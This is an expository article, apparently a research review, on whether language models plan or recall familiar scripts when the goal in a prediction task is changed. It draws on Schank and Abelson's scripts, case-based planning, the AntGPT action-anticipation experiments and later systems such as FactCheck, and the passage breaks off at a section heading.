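# Do language models plan or recall scripts? What changing the goal in a prediction task shows

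## Scripts, plans and what a changed goal can show

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of words, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "so long and thanks for" as their example: a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15, and leave very little for "of". To write a longer passage, a computer draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference has no bearing on what follows.)

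A model learns its probabilities by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Much of that text describes people doing things, in recipes, manuals, diaries and novels, so the model can also predict actions. If someone in a text has taken a mug from the drying rack and set it on the counter, and they want tea, a good model will predict that they fill the kettle and fetch a tea bag. If they want instant coffee instead, it will predict a spoonful of coffee in place of the tea bag.

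Two processes could explain that switch. The model may have worked out which actions lead from a mug on a counter to a cup of coffee, or it may have recalled the usual steps for making coffee, which appear throughout its training text. In an ordinary kitchen, both processes would produce the same output. If the kettle were broken, the outputs might differ, because a system that works out the steps can find another way to boil water, while one that recalls them will keep predicting the kettle. The AntGPT experiment of 2023–24 made this kind of switch for actions in video and called the result "counterfactual" prediction.

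### How a stated goal changes a prediction

The model gives $p(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k} \mid a_1, \dots, a_t, g)$, the probability of the next $k$ actions given the actions so far and a goal $g$. Conditioning on a goal means including it in the text that the model continues. A goal change replaces $g$ with another goal and leaves the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ unchanged.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers an explanation for why one extra sentence can change the prediction. Writers have particular beliefs and aims, and a model has to pick up on these to predict their texts well. In one example, GPT-3 continued a story about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. It had a character named Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate when the story called Pat a physicist, but that the ball would land first when the story described Pat as new to the demonstration.

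Andreas also trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents by three types of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another set, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Although the documents had no author labels, a simple classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

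The experiment helps explain why a model would respond to a stated goal, and it shows that the response need not involve planning. The documents were lists of statements, with no actions and no steps that had to happen in order, so the network had nothing to plan. It only had to identify which kind of text it was processing. "She wants coffee" could work the same way on a larger model, by marking the text as one of the many in which people make coffee.

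### Scripts and plans

The distinction between looking up steps and working them out is much older than language models. In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson were trying to get programs to understand stories, which leave most things out. A reader who learns that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left knows that he also ate. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) supplied this missing knowledge as scripts, which their program SAM used to follow stories about everyday situations.

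In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank defines a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". His restaurant script has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each action creates the conditions for the next. The script can branch, since a customer may order from a waiter or pick up food at a cafeteria counter. The branches meet again at the points that define the activity, which for a restaurant are eating and paying.

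People agree closely on such sequences. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do in familiar situations. For the restaurant, 33 students produced 730 mentions of actions, and only four were actions that no other student listed. If members of a culture share a routine this closely, their writing will contain many traces of it, though often partial ones. As Bower and colleagues remark, reciting a script in full is normally boring, so the texts that spell out every step are mostly instructions and recipes.

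Scripts cover only situations someone has met before. Schank uses a hungry bear to illustrate the difference between scripts and plans. A bear that has always lived in the same forest follows a script when it goes to the same bees' nest and takes the honey. A bear new to the woods, which knows only what it likes to eat, has to make a plan to find food, get close to it and take it. Each of these subgoals may need its own plan, for instance if another animal has the food and the bear must bargain for it or steal it. Schank distinguishes creating a plan from writing down one that works, and says a bear that uses a stored plan for getting food has "cheated".

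That remark also applies to language models, because a reader of the output sees only the finished sequence. Whether someone uses a script or a plan also depends on experience. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson expect a person who meets a situation often to acquire a script for it. They attribute people's ability to handle new situations to the mechanisms that underlie scripts. A situation that would force most people to plan, such as getting a car out of deep sand, may be familiar to a model that has read hundreds of accounts of it.

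In research on automated planning, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one that satisfies a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a package that has to get from Paris to London by truck. The truck can drive only between connected cities, and driving changes its location. A planner therefore needs the current state, the goal, and an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes.

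Looking up a script requires much less than planning does. It needs only the goal and enough of the situation to find the right place in the sequence. Both use the goal, so changing the goal affects both. Planning also needs an action model, which a lookup can do without, but changing the goal leaves that model unchanged.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" for two procedures. One is to edit the input and compare the outputs. The other is to ask what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different, which *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) phrases as "What if I had done ... ?"

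*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which runs from association (what goes with what) through intervention (what happens if we change something) to counterfactuals (what would have happened). A language model draws its words at random. Running it once with "tea" and again with "coffee" is an intervention in Pearl's terms. The second run makes fresh draws and yields a new, unrelated sample, so part of the difference between the outputs may be due to luck. A counterfactual in the strict sense is what the original run would have produced with a different goal but the same random draws.

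Most goal changes are edits to the text, which is often good enough for the question of planning or recall, but they need a control. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the common practice of editing one factor in a prompt and attributing any change in the answer to that factor. Across 919 clinical questions, switching the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9 per cent of the time, and paraphrasing a sentence without altering its meaning changed it 14.1 per cent of the time. The difference could not be distinguished from chance. A figure for how often predictions change after a goal change therefore means little without a figure for how often they change when the original goal is only reworded, for example from "a cup of tea" to "some tea".

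A switch from tea to coffee would probably pass that test easily, since it changes what the person needs to fetch. Passing would show that the goal affects the prediction, but not how.

### Four explanations

Suppose, then, that the prediction really does follow the goal. At least four accounts of this are possible.

- **Verbatim recall.** The model reproduces a sequence of steps that occurs in its training text.
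- **Recall by goal.** The model uses the goal to pick out a stored script and continues it, without working out whether the steps fit the situation.
- **Recall with adaptation.** The model retrieves a script and alters the steps that do not fit.
- **Planning.** The model works out a sequence from the situation, the goal and an action model.

Recall by goal is close to how Bower and colleagues describe people's everyday use of scripts. In their account, a person who wants to satisfy hunger selects from memory a routine that normally ends in a full stomach. The person then tries to bring about the conditions for starting the routine, such as having money, and this further step already requires a little planning.

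Computer scientists have long studied adaptation under the name case-based planning. In Hanks and Weld's *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* (1995), the program first retrieves a plan that worked in similar circumstances. It then adds, removes or reorders steps, or changes the objects they apply to, until the plan reaches the new goal. Finally, it stores the result for later use.

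The best-known program of this type is *CHEF* (Hammond, 1986), a planner for Szechwan dishes that stored successful recipes, indexed by the goals they satisfied and the problems they avoided. It also stored its failures, indexed by the features that predict them. In one run, the goal was a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF retrieved a recipe for beef with green beans, replaced the beans with broccoli, and ran the new recipe through a simulation of cooking. The broccoli came out soggy because the beef had released liquid into the pan. CHEF identified this cause and changed the recipe to fry the two ingredients separately.

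CHEF used both recall and planning. It retrieved nearly the whole recipe, but repairing the recipe required an action model, in this case knowledge of what frying does to beef and what liquid does to broccoli. Language models probably also combine the two, so it is more useful to find out whether they use an action model at all to get from the goal to the predicted steps than to ask whether they recall or plan.

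Theory gives some idea of when a mixture like CHEF's becomes full planning. Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* proves that adapting a given plan to a new problem is in general as hard as planning from scratch, although a library with additional information can help in some cases. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) looks for conditions under which reuse is provably tractable, and considers, among other quantities, the number of steps that the repair adds. Adaptation is therefore a shortcut mainly when the stored plan is nearly right. If a test changes only one small part of a familiar routine, a model could pass it by recalling the routine and patching it slightly.

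### One kitchen, three changes

In the mug example, the kitchen has a kettle, a hob with a saucepan, and a cupboard that holds tea bags and instant coffee. The person wants tea and has put a mug from the drying rack on the counter. In the usual script, the person then fills the kettle, switches it on, takes a tea bag from the cupboard, puts it in the mug, pours the water, waits, and takes the bag out. The table gives the prediction to expect under each of the four explanations after a single change.

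| Change | Verbatim recall | Recall by goal | Recall with adaptation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is now instant coffee | The coffee steps of some training text, perhaps with items this kitchen lacks | Kettle on, coffee into the mug, pour, stir | Kettle on, coffee into the mug, pour, stir | Kettle on, coffee into the mug, pour, stir |
| The kettle is missing; the goal is still tea | The kettle steps, unless a training text describes tea without a kettle | The kettle steps | The saucepan replaces the kettle; the other steps stay | Boil water in the saucepan, then make tea as usual |
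| Switching on the kettle now locks the cupboard; the goal is still tea | Kettle on first, tea bag afterwards | Kettle on first, tea bag afterwards | The usual order if the repair only replaces missing items; tea bag first if it traces effects | Tea bag out of the cupboard first, then kettle on |

The coffee row does little to distinguish the explanations. The coffee script works in this kitchen without changes, and a planner would arrive at the same steps because they are the sensible ones. Even verbatim recall may give the same answer, because coffee is such a common drink.

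A goal change can better distinguish recall by goal from adaptation and planning if it conflicts with something the person has already done. Suppose the tea bag is in the mug when the goal becomes coffee. Recall by goal predicts that the person makes coffee with the tea bag still in the mug, whereas adaptation and planning both predict that the person removes the bag or takes another mug. Swapping one everyday goal for another when either could still follow creates no such conflict.

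If a model responds sensibly when the kettle is taken away, that is evidence against it simply recalling a script for the goal. Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023), in *PLASMA*, built a large set of everyday plans with conditions of this sort, such as having no sharp tool. But people write about such situations, including campers making tea in saucepans. A model could have a separate script for that, and the added condition would then only help it retrieve the more specific script.

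The locked cupboard is a rule change, which alters what an action does but keeps the goal the same. No text is likely to describe a kettle that locks a cupboard. Each step of the old script also looks fine on its own, and the conflict appears only if one traces the effects of switching on the kettle to the point when the person needs a tea bag. A language model that has the person get the tea bag before switching on the kettle has very probably used an action model, whether it built the sequence from scratch or repaired an old one, as CHEF did.

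A failure on the same problem would be harder to interpret, because the model might have planned with its ordinary knowledge of kettles and overlooked the new rule. Predicting what a person will do adds a second difficulty, because people act out of habit and ignorance. Someone who does not know about the lock will switch the kettle on first, so a model that predicts this is correct. For the test to work, the text has to state that the person knows the rule.

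### What many goals could reveal

A single goal change is weak evidence, but a large and demanding set of them can in principle provide much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have.

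From the choices of such an agent one can recover an action model. The procedure is to offer it either-or goals whose two halves are incompatible. The agent's first move gives away which half it is more likely to complete, and with enough well-chosen pairs an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action has a given effect. The error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ obeys

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

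For an effect that occurs half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, goals of 51 steps give an estimate of the probability to within about 0.11, and goals of 201 steps to within about 0.05. The proof does not work for goals that the agent must attain with its next action, and Richens and colleagues show that even perfect performance on those goals allows no informative estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings, using only goals with two alternatives.

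The switch from tea to coffee falls far short of these conditions. It involves only two goals, both familiar, and the usual observation is that the prediction changed, whereas the theorem requires the agent to succeed. Even meeting the conditions would not show how the agent chooses, because the theorem concerns the information in the agent's choices and holds whatever its internal workings. An agent that only looked up moves in an immense table, which listed a good move for every goal and every history, would meet them.

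## AntGPT: forecasting a person's actions under a different goal

*AntGPT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model trained on many recipes and how-to guides can help forecast what a person in a video will do next. Most of the paper measures accuracy. In part of an appendix, the researchers kept a person's observed actions, replaced the goal, and printed the forecasts for the original and new goals side by side.

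### Eight actions seen, twenty to predict

Action anticipation means predicting the sequence of actions a person in a video will perform next. The paper's main dataset, Ego4D, contains video from cameras people wore in daily life. The first release of its forecasting subset has 1,723 clips, about 116 hours of video from 53 kinds of situation. Each clip consists of short segments, each labeled with one verb and one noun, such as "wash plate", from a list of 115 verbs and 478 nouns. A system receives eight segments and has to predict the next 20 labels in order.

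The labels leave out the person's goal. A "bottom-up" system does without it and predicts the future actions directly from the observed video $V$. A "top-down" system first infers a goal, $g = G(V)$, and then predicts from both:

$$\hat{a}_{T+1}, \dots, \hat{a}_{T+20} = F(V, g),$$

where $T$ is the last observed segment. The inferred goal comes from the same video as everything else. It can add knowledge of what people with that goal usually do, but it adds no new facts about this person, which matters for reading the accuracy scores.

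The language models in the experiment could read only text, so AntGPT turns the video into words. A recognition network labels each segment with a verb and a noun, based on four frames. The eight resulting pairs are the language model's only information about the scene, and some are wrong. In one clip, a person adjusted a paintbrush, took a container, dipped into it and painted a wall. The network's first labels for this clip were "put stick", "put stick" and "pull string", followed by "paint wall".

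A planner needs to know the current state, but eight verb–noun pairs convey very little of it. They leave out where the objects are, which tools are within reach and whether the tap is running. The model has to fill these gaps from its general knowledge of the activity, so the set-up favours recalling scripts.

For the forecasts with a stated goal, AntGPT relies on in-context learning: the prompt contains a few solved examples, and the model continues the pattern without any further training. To infer goals, the examples pair a list of actions with a goal. One of them lists taking, washing and putting down forks, knives and spoons, followed by "clean tableware". To forecast actions, each example gives a goal, the observed actions and the actions that came next. For a goal change, the researchers edited only the words after "Goal:" in the query, which has the same form but stops at the arrow:

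`Goal: fix machine Observed actions: screw screwdriver, hold pedal, ... =>`

### Six changed goals

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo inferred the original goals. For each one, the researchers wrote an alternative they considered equally reasonable given the same actions, then ran the prompt with both goals. They published six pairs of forecasts but no score. The table gives a few actions from each forecast.

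| Objects in the observed actions | Inferred goal and forecast | Altered goal and forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver, pedal, lever, pipe | *Fix machine*: tighten bolt, adjust lever, turn screw, tighten nut | *Examine machine*: read gauge, remove cover, test machine, record data |
| Plant, trimmer, soil | *Gardening or trimming plants*: trim plant, put trimmer, spread soil | *Harvesting crops*: cut plant, fill basket, carry basket, pour soil |
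| Ladder, rod, metal | *Construction site*: move metal, lift metal, adjust metal | *Build a house*: take hammer, drive nail, measure wood, cut wood |
| Wood | *Building firewood stack*: put wood, hold wood | *Woodworking*: take saw, cut wood, put sandpaper, apply paint |
| Shirt | *Get dressed*: put shirt, take pants, take jacket, take bag | *Organize clothes*: put shirt, take pants, take hanger, tidy closet |
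| Faucet, plate | *Clean kitchen sink*: take soap, rinse sink, wipe sink | *Wash dishes*: wash cup, wash bowl, dry dish |

Zhao and colleagues highlight the machine example on the project's web page. From the same eight observed actions, the model forecasts many actions involving bolts, screws and nuts when the goal is "fix machine". When the goal is "examine machine", it forecasts reading a gauge, testing the machine and recording data.

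Forecasts under a new goal sometimes still include the old activity. When the goal is harvesting, the model predicts cutting plants and carrying a basket, as expected, but then ends with several rounds of pouring, putting and taking soil. The person had been taking soil for the last five observed actions, and the model seems to have continued that as well as the harvest. Both the goal and the observed actions in the prompt evidently have some influence on the output.

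Zhao and colleagues conclude from these examples that the model uses the goals "to predict (or plan)" the actions that follow. They advise inferring goals more accurately and considering several plausible ones, since a wrong goal can lead to a wrong forecast. That advice holds however the model gets from goal to actions, but the six pairs do not provide enough evidence that it plans.

### Predicting or planning

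The appendix shows only one forecast per goal. Two runs with the goal "get dressed" would probably also differ because of random sampling, and repeat runs would have shown by how much. The difference between the two clothes forecasts could plausibly be due to chance, since both start with the same three actions (put shirt, take pants, put pants) and both later include a jacket. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the sink forecasts, where the person wipes the sink in one and handles cups, bowls, pots and pans in the other. So the goal very probably affects the forecasts, at least in the clearer pairs.

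Nor did the researchers check whether the person could carry out the predicted actions. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FactCheck*, offer a way to do this for any forecast made of verbs and nouns. For a predicted action with verb $v_k$ and noun $n_k$, they set three conditions:

$$n_k \in \mathcal{N}_{\text{obs}}, \qquad v_k \in \text{Aff}(n_k), \qquad \text{Post}(v_{t^*}) \in \text{Pre}(v_k).$$

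The object has to be among those observed so far, which rules out "cut cheese" in a kitchen with no cheese. It also has to allow the action, which rules out "open cucumber". Finally, the last action on the object, $v_{t^*}$, has to have left it in a state that allows the new action, which rules out opening a fridge that is already open. This last condition needs an action model, though a very small one.

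The house example fails the first condition badly. The person had measured a ladder, put down rods six times and put down some metal. The inferred goal was "construction site", which is more a place than a goal, and the forecast under it is more lifting and adjusting of metal. Under "build a house", the forecast includes a hammer, nails and wood, which don't appear in the observed actions, and none of the published steps involve the rods.

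Recall by goal predicts this forecast, because the goal brings up the usual picture of house-building, at least where people build houses of timber, and the model continues it. Under recall with adaptation, the model should have kept the routine but used the materials at hand. A planner would have needed to work out how rods and a ladder could help build a house. It might have had the person join the rods into scaffolding, or lay them as reinforcement before pouring concrete. The forecast looks much more like a retrieved script than like an adapted script or a plan.

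This is only one example, and it has weaknesses. The published forecast leaves out some steps. The task is to predict people, who do not always finish one job before starting another, so a real builder might well put down a bundle of rods and pick up a hammer. "Build a house" is also so large a goal that almost any 20 actions on a building site would count as progress towards it. The availability condition is strict, too. If the camera has seen only a plate in a kitchen, a forecast that includes cups breaks the condition, even though most kitchens have cups. Cao and colleagues treat the condition as a priority for observed objects, meant to keep invented ones out.

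The same tendency appears elsewhere in the paper. In one clip the recognised actions were taking and operating a phone and then operating a tablet, five times in a row. When the researchers asked the model to name the goal before forecasting, it answered "using electronic devices" and predicted that the person would take a computer and open it. No computer appears in the observed actions, but the word "devices" covers computers, and that seems to have been enough for the model to predict one.

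In several of the six pairs, the forecast under the altered goal also includes fewer of the objects at hand. The forecast for the inferred goal, "fix machine", still includes the levers, pedal and pipe. The published part of the forecast for the altered goal, "examine machine", mentions none of them and has a gauge, a circuit and a panel. An inferred goal tends to fit the observed actions because the model derived it from them. The altered goal was not derived that way, so it shows how the model forecasts when the goal fits less well. In these cases, the model mostly predicts the use of standard equipment for the new activity.

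One passage in the machine forecast does look like planning. The person loosens a screw, removes a cover, examines a circuit and finally closes a panel. Each of the first three steps makes the next one possible. But written instructions for inspecting a machine list the steps in this order too, and a model trained on enough of them would produce the order without working out what a screw does.

Another difficulty is that most of the goals name their own typical actions. "Wash dishes" contains the verb "wash" and suggests things to wash. "Examine machine" yields "examine circuit" and "test machine". A program that only listed verbs and nouns that often appear near the goal's words would do quite well on these examples. A goal such as "leave the kitchen as she found it" would be harder, because it names no action and the right steps depend on what she has already moved.

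The researchers chose alternative goals that suited the observed actions equally well. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means most of the pairs, such as tea and coffee, do little to distinguish recall from planning. The house example is the clearest exception, and it favours recall.

### How much a goal improves the forecast

The rest of the paper reports scores, which bear on the question less directly but draw on far more data. For Ego4D, the score is an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps of neighbouring items that turn the predicted sequence into the true one. Suppose a person washes, dries, stacks and leaves, but the forecast was wash, stack, dry, leave. Swapping "stack" and "dry" corrects the forecast, so the distance is 1, or 0.25 when divided by the four items.

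Ego4D sequences have 20 items, so each edit adds 0.05 to the score. A system may submit five forecasts for a clip, and only the closest counts. Verbs and nouns are scored separately, and a third score counts an action as correct only if both words are right. AntGPT's best result on this third score was 0.877, or between 17 and 18 edits for 20 actions. By this measure nearly everything in the forecast was wrong, even though AntGPT was the best system at the time. The score penalizes correct actions predicted in the wrong order, and people do things in no fixed order.

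The table compares forecasts with and without an inferred goal on the validation clips of Ego4D's first release. Lower is better.

| System | Verbs, no goal | Verbs, with goal | Nouns, no goal | Nouns, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 0.735 | 0.724 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.717 |
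| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The vision network works from image features, and the only language model involved is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which supplied the goals. Adding a goal improves the network's verb score by 0.011, or about one edit in every five clips. The order of the actions does not matter on two cooking datasets, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, where a system ranks the verbs that may occur in the rest of the video. Its score (mean average precision, with a maximum of 100) is higher when the verbs that do occur are ranked near the top. Inferred goals raised the score from 38.2 to 40.1 on EPIC-Kitchens-55 and from 78.7 to 80.2 on EGTEA Gaze+. Goals from the videos' own titles and descriptions raised the scores slightly more, to 40.9 and 81.6. Rare verbs gained most, with their score on EGTEA Gaze+ rising from 68.3 to 72.9.

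A goal can therefore help predict what comes next, but using it doesn't require planning. The vision network predicts all its future actions in parallel, and in training it could simply learn which actions go with which goals. We would expect scripts to produce a gain of this size, so the gain is little evidence about whether a language model does anything more than follow scripts.

Stating the goal no longer helps once the language models are fine-tuned on Ego4D's action sequences. Verb scores hardly change and noun scores get slightly worse. The verb differences of 0.002 and 0.004 are smaller than the margin of 0.008 that Zhao and colleagues give for their final verb score on the first release. They take the lack of improvement to mean that the language model already infers the goal from the observed actions, so stating it is redundant.

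That may be right, but a model with no notion of a goal could produce the same numbers. People often paint after "dip brush", for example, and often wash something else after "wash plate". Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, measured the strength of such patterns on a different benchmark of 15,002 episodes. They listed the five most likely next actions, first using only overall frequency and then also using the previous action. Adding the previous action raised the chance that the list contained the right one by 38.7 percentage points. They could also infer a person's goal about equally well after scrambling the order of the parts, so inferring a goal, at least on that benchmark, takes little more than noticing which things occur together.

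AntGPT's results are consistent with the simpler account. Given only the last observed action, the language model scored 0.734 for verbs and 0.748 for nouns. Adding seven more actions improved the scores to 0.707 and 0.719, a little over half an edit for each. The extra actions might make the goal clearer, or they might just make it easier to tell which objects the person is using.

The supposed inference also went wrong in some cases. In one clip the recognised actions included putting down a jug and some ice, and the person went on mixing the ice, but the model forecast scooping curry and rice. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a failure to infer the long-term goal. It could equally be that the words led the model to the wrong routine, that of serving food.

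The bottom row of the table is closest to the set-up of the six examples, because the model is prompted and the prompt includes a goal. Adding the goal made the verb score worse by 0.017, or a third of an edit, and left the noun score unchanged. When the model was instead asked to name a goal and then forecast in a single answer, it scored 0.756 for verbs and 0.725 for nouns, which were improvements of 0.002 and 0.003 over using no goal. AntGPT calls the benefit of explicit goals here marginal.

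The six examples show that the goal clearly changes what the model predicts, but on average the change does not improve the prediction. Recalling a script for each goal would explain this, because the usual script for a roughly correct goal may be no closer to what the person does than a simple continuation of the observed actions. But a planner would also gain nothing if the goal was wrong, or if the person pursued the correct goal in a different way. Goals from a reliable source would have helped to distinguish recall from planning, as they did for the vision network, but the prompted model received only inferred goals.

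Naming the goal sometimes improves predictions, as in an example from a card game. The recognition network had labelled all eight observed actions "play card". Without a goal, the model mostly went on repeating "play card". When it first named the goal, "playing card", it predicted alternately taking and putting down cards, and the verb distance fell from 0.95 to 0.45. The goal only repeated words already in the action labels, but stating it seems to have moved the model from copying a pattern to recalling what people do in a card game, which fits the idea of a script well.

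### Nonsense words and a small copy

In the first of two further experiments on the knowledge behind the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues replaced the words in the action labels. In one version, they consistently replaced each verb and noun with a random word from the dictionary, so "open window" might become "eat monitor" throughout. In another, they replaced the words with numbers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on each version separately.

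The second experiment used distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce both the probabilities of a large network and the correct answers. The small network had 91 million parameters, 1.3 per cent of the large model's size. The scores below are for the test clips of Ego4D's second release, and lower is again better.

| Model | Verbs | Nouns | Whole actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary words | 0.679 | 0.676 | 0.891 |
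| Llama 2 7B, shuffled words | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 7B, numbers | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.907 |
| 91M network, trained from scratch | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.912 |
| 91M network, copy of the 7B model | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.883 |

Zhao and colleagues call the loss from the unfamiliar labels severe, but it is small when counted in edits. For verbs, shuffling the words adds about 0.4 of an edit, and using numbers adds about 0.9. All the scores in this task are close together, though, so it helps to compare the losses with the large model's lead over the small network trained from scratch. Shuffling removes roughly half of that lead for both verbs and nouns. Numbers put the large model behind the small network on verbs but worsen its score on nouns by almost nothing, which is odd if the loss of meaning is the whole explanation.

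So familiar words do help, and the model must be drawing on something it learned before it saw any of these videos. The experiment doesn't show whether that is a stored routine for painting or an action model of what a brush does, because both would be harder to use once "paint" became "eat". The performance that survives comes from fine-tuning on thousands of relabelled sequences, which lets the model learn afresh that one nonsense pair tends to follow another. Renaming in formal planning removes much of this help, because there each problem states what its actions do and the model has to work from that statement.

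The small copy matched its teacher, Llama 2, on nouns and did slightly better on verbs and whole actions. A network of the same size trained on the data alone did clearly worse, so the copy's advantage came from the large model. Whatever Llama 2 contributes to these forecasts evidently fits into 91 million parameters. A network that small could fairly easily hold a set of common action sequences, but it would be hard to fit in broad knowledge of what actions require and change.

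This is only moderate evidence for recall. Small networks can learn to plan in a narrow domain, and a student model has to match its teacher only on the kind of clip it learned from, which it could do by a different method. Zhao and colleagues scored the two models on ordinary clips. Changed goals or unfamiliar activities would have been a more informative test, because a teacher that planned should have outperformed a student that had only memorised the teacher's usual predictions.

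### Action anticipation in 2026

AntGPT's accuracy is now of historical interest, but its general design is still used. Soleimani and colleagues describe the sequence of visual encoder, action recogniser and fine-tuned language model as the standard template, and the winner of the 2025 Ego4D challenge also used it. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision and Intention Boost Large Language Model in Long-Term Action Anticipation*, objected that text alone loses too much of the scene. Their system, ICVL, infers the person's intention from the video and passes visual features to the language model along with the text.

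*Intention-Guided Cognitive Reasoning for Egocentric Long-Term Action Anticipation*, a 2026 conference paper by Chu, Zhang and colleagues, compared their system INSIGHT with AntGPT and ICVL. On the validation clips of Ego4D's second release, the score for whole actions, where lower is better, is 0.893 for AntGPT, 0.857 for ICVL and 0.846 for INSIGHT. INSIGHT improves on AntGPT by a little under one edit per 20 actions. INSIGHT and ICVL use language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026, so these scores don't indicate how well the strongest models could do.

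INSIGHT generates a description of the scene, then an intention, then a list of actions. Part of its training reward depended on how close the intention was to one generated by GPT-4.1. The score was 0.857 without that part of the reward and 0.861 without both the description and the intention. An explicit goal therefore still helps a much later system slightly, by about a fifth of an edit.

General language models have since nearly caught up with AntGPT. Huang, Hilliges and colleagues, who built another early system, reported in *Palm* (2023) that off-the-shelf language models did poorly on the Ego4D task without examples. In 2026, the FactCheck researchers tested Grok 4.1 Fast on EGTEA Gaze+, giving it the observed actions and a one-sentence summary of the person's likely goal and surroundings. Without training on the dataset, it scored 78.2, or 79.6 with a few examples in the prompt, close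 to AntGPT's 80.2. The improvement is considerable, even though EGTEA Gaze+ is an easier test than Ego4D, with only 19 verbs and no credit for order.

Researchers have also begun to check whether forecasts make sense in the scene, which is more relevant to the question of planning. FactCheck uses one model to draft the forecast and another to test each action against the three conditions. In a clip of someone making a continental breakfast, the person had turned the tap on and then off. The predictions from the drafting model, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, included opening a cup and turning off the tap. The checking model, Grok 4.1 Fast, identified from the history that the tap was already off and changed the two steps to taking a cup and turning on the tap. Both corrections matched what the person did.

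"Turn off faucet" is a plausible action in a kitchen, so a system that continues typical sequences will often predict it, but a system that kept track of the tap would not predict it here. The drafting model therefore seems to have relied on what usually happens, at least at this point. The checking model could apply the missing knowledge when prompted to reconstruct the state step by step. A language model may thus have an adequate action model without using it to forecast, so a failure in an ordinary forecast does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

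Checking feasibility had a modest effect on accuracy. The full FactCheck system scored 81.8 on EGTEA Gaze+, compared with 81.0 without the checker. On rare verbs, it scored slightly higher without the checker, 74.4 against 73.6, perhaps because a strict checker also rejects unusual actions that people do perform.

Soleimani and colleagues found a related discrepancy. Their system follows rules about which actions, activities and intentions can go together, and 96.8 per cent of its forecasts satisfied all the logical constraints in the evaluation, compared with only 73.9 per cent of the true episodes. Their benchmark assembles its episodes from shorter recordings, so the 73.9 per cent figure may not hold for everyday life. Still, the result shows that a forecast can be more orderly than the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A benchmark that scores agreement with what people did next can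 reward a model for reproducing their habits, and may even penalise a good plan.

### A robot video with another task's instructions

*EA-WM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a goal change to robot video. Its model generates video of a robot at work from the first frame of a scene and a written instruction. One version also receives a guide to the robot's movements, an animated drawing of the arm's joints and grippers from the camera's viewpoint.

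Yang and colleagues ran what they call a counterfactual test. They took the first frame of a task in which the robot beats a block with a hammer, then generated one video with the original instruction and movements and another with the instruction and movements for adjusting a bottle. The videos began alike, but the arm soon took a different path in each, while the surroundings stayed largely the same. They conclude that the model does not just produce a "canonical continuation" of the first frame, which is close to saying that it does not just replay a script.

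The conclusion is fair within its limits, but the test is weaker than AntGPT's in one important way. It changes both the instruction and the drawing of the movements, and the drawing already shows where the arm should go. A model that ignored the instruction and traced the drawing would have passed. The evidence is also a single pair of tasks, which the researchers judged by eye from the path of the arm. A scene laid out for hammering a block may not contain a bottle to adjust, so the model could follow its new instructions without responding to what was on the table.

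EA-WM generates video rather than a list of steps, so even a clean result would bear only indirectly on language models. A cleaner test was possible with the other version of EA-WM, which receives only the first frame and the instruction and has to generate the movements itself. Swapping the instruction in that version would change only the goal.

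## Changing the goal while holding chance fixed or checking against a simulator

AntGPT's six pairs of forecasts did not show how much of each difference was due to chance or whether the changed forecasts were accurate. To rule out chance, researchers have since either run the model many times or reused the random numbers from the first run. To check whether a changed prediction is right, they have rerun a simulator with the changed goal and compared the prediction with the result.

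### Many runs instead of two

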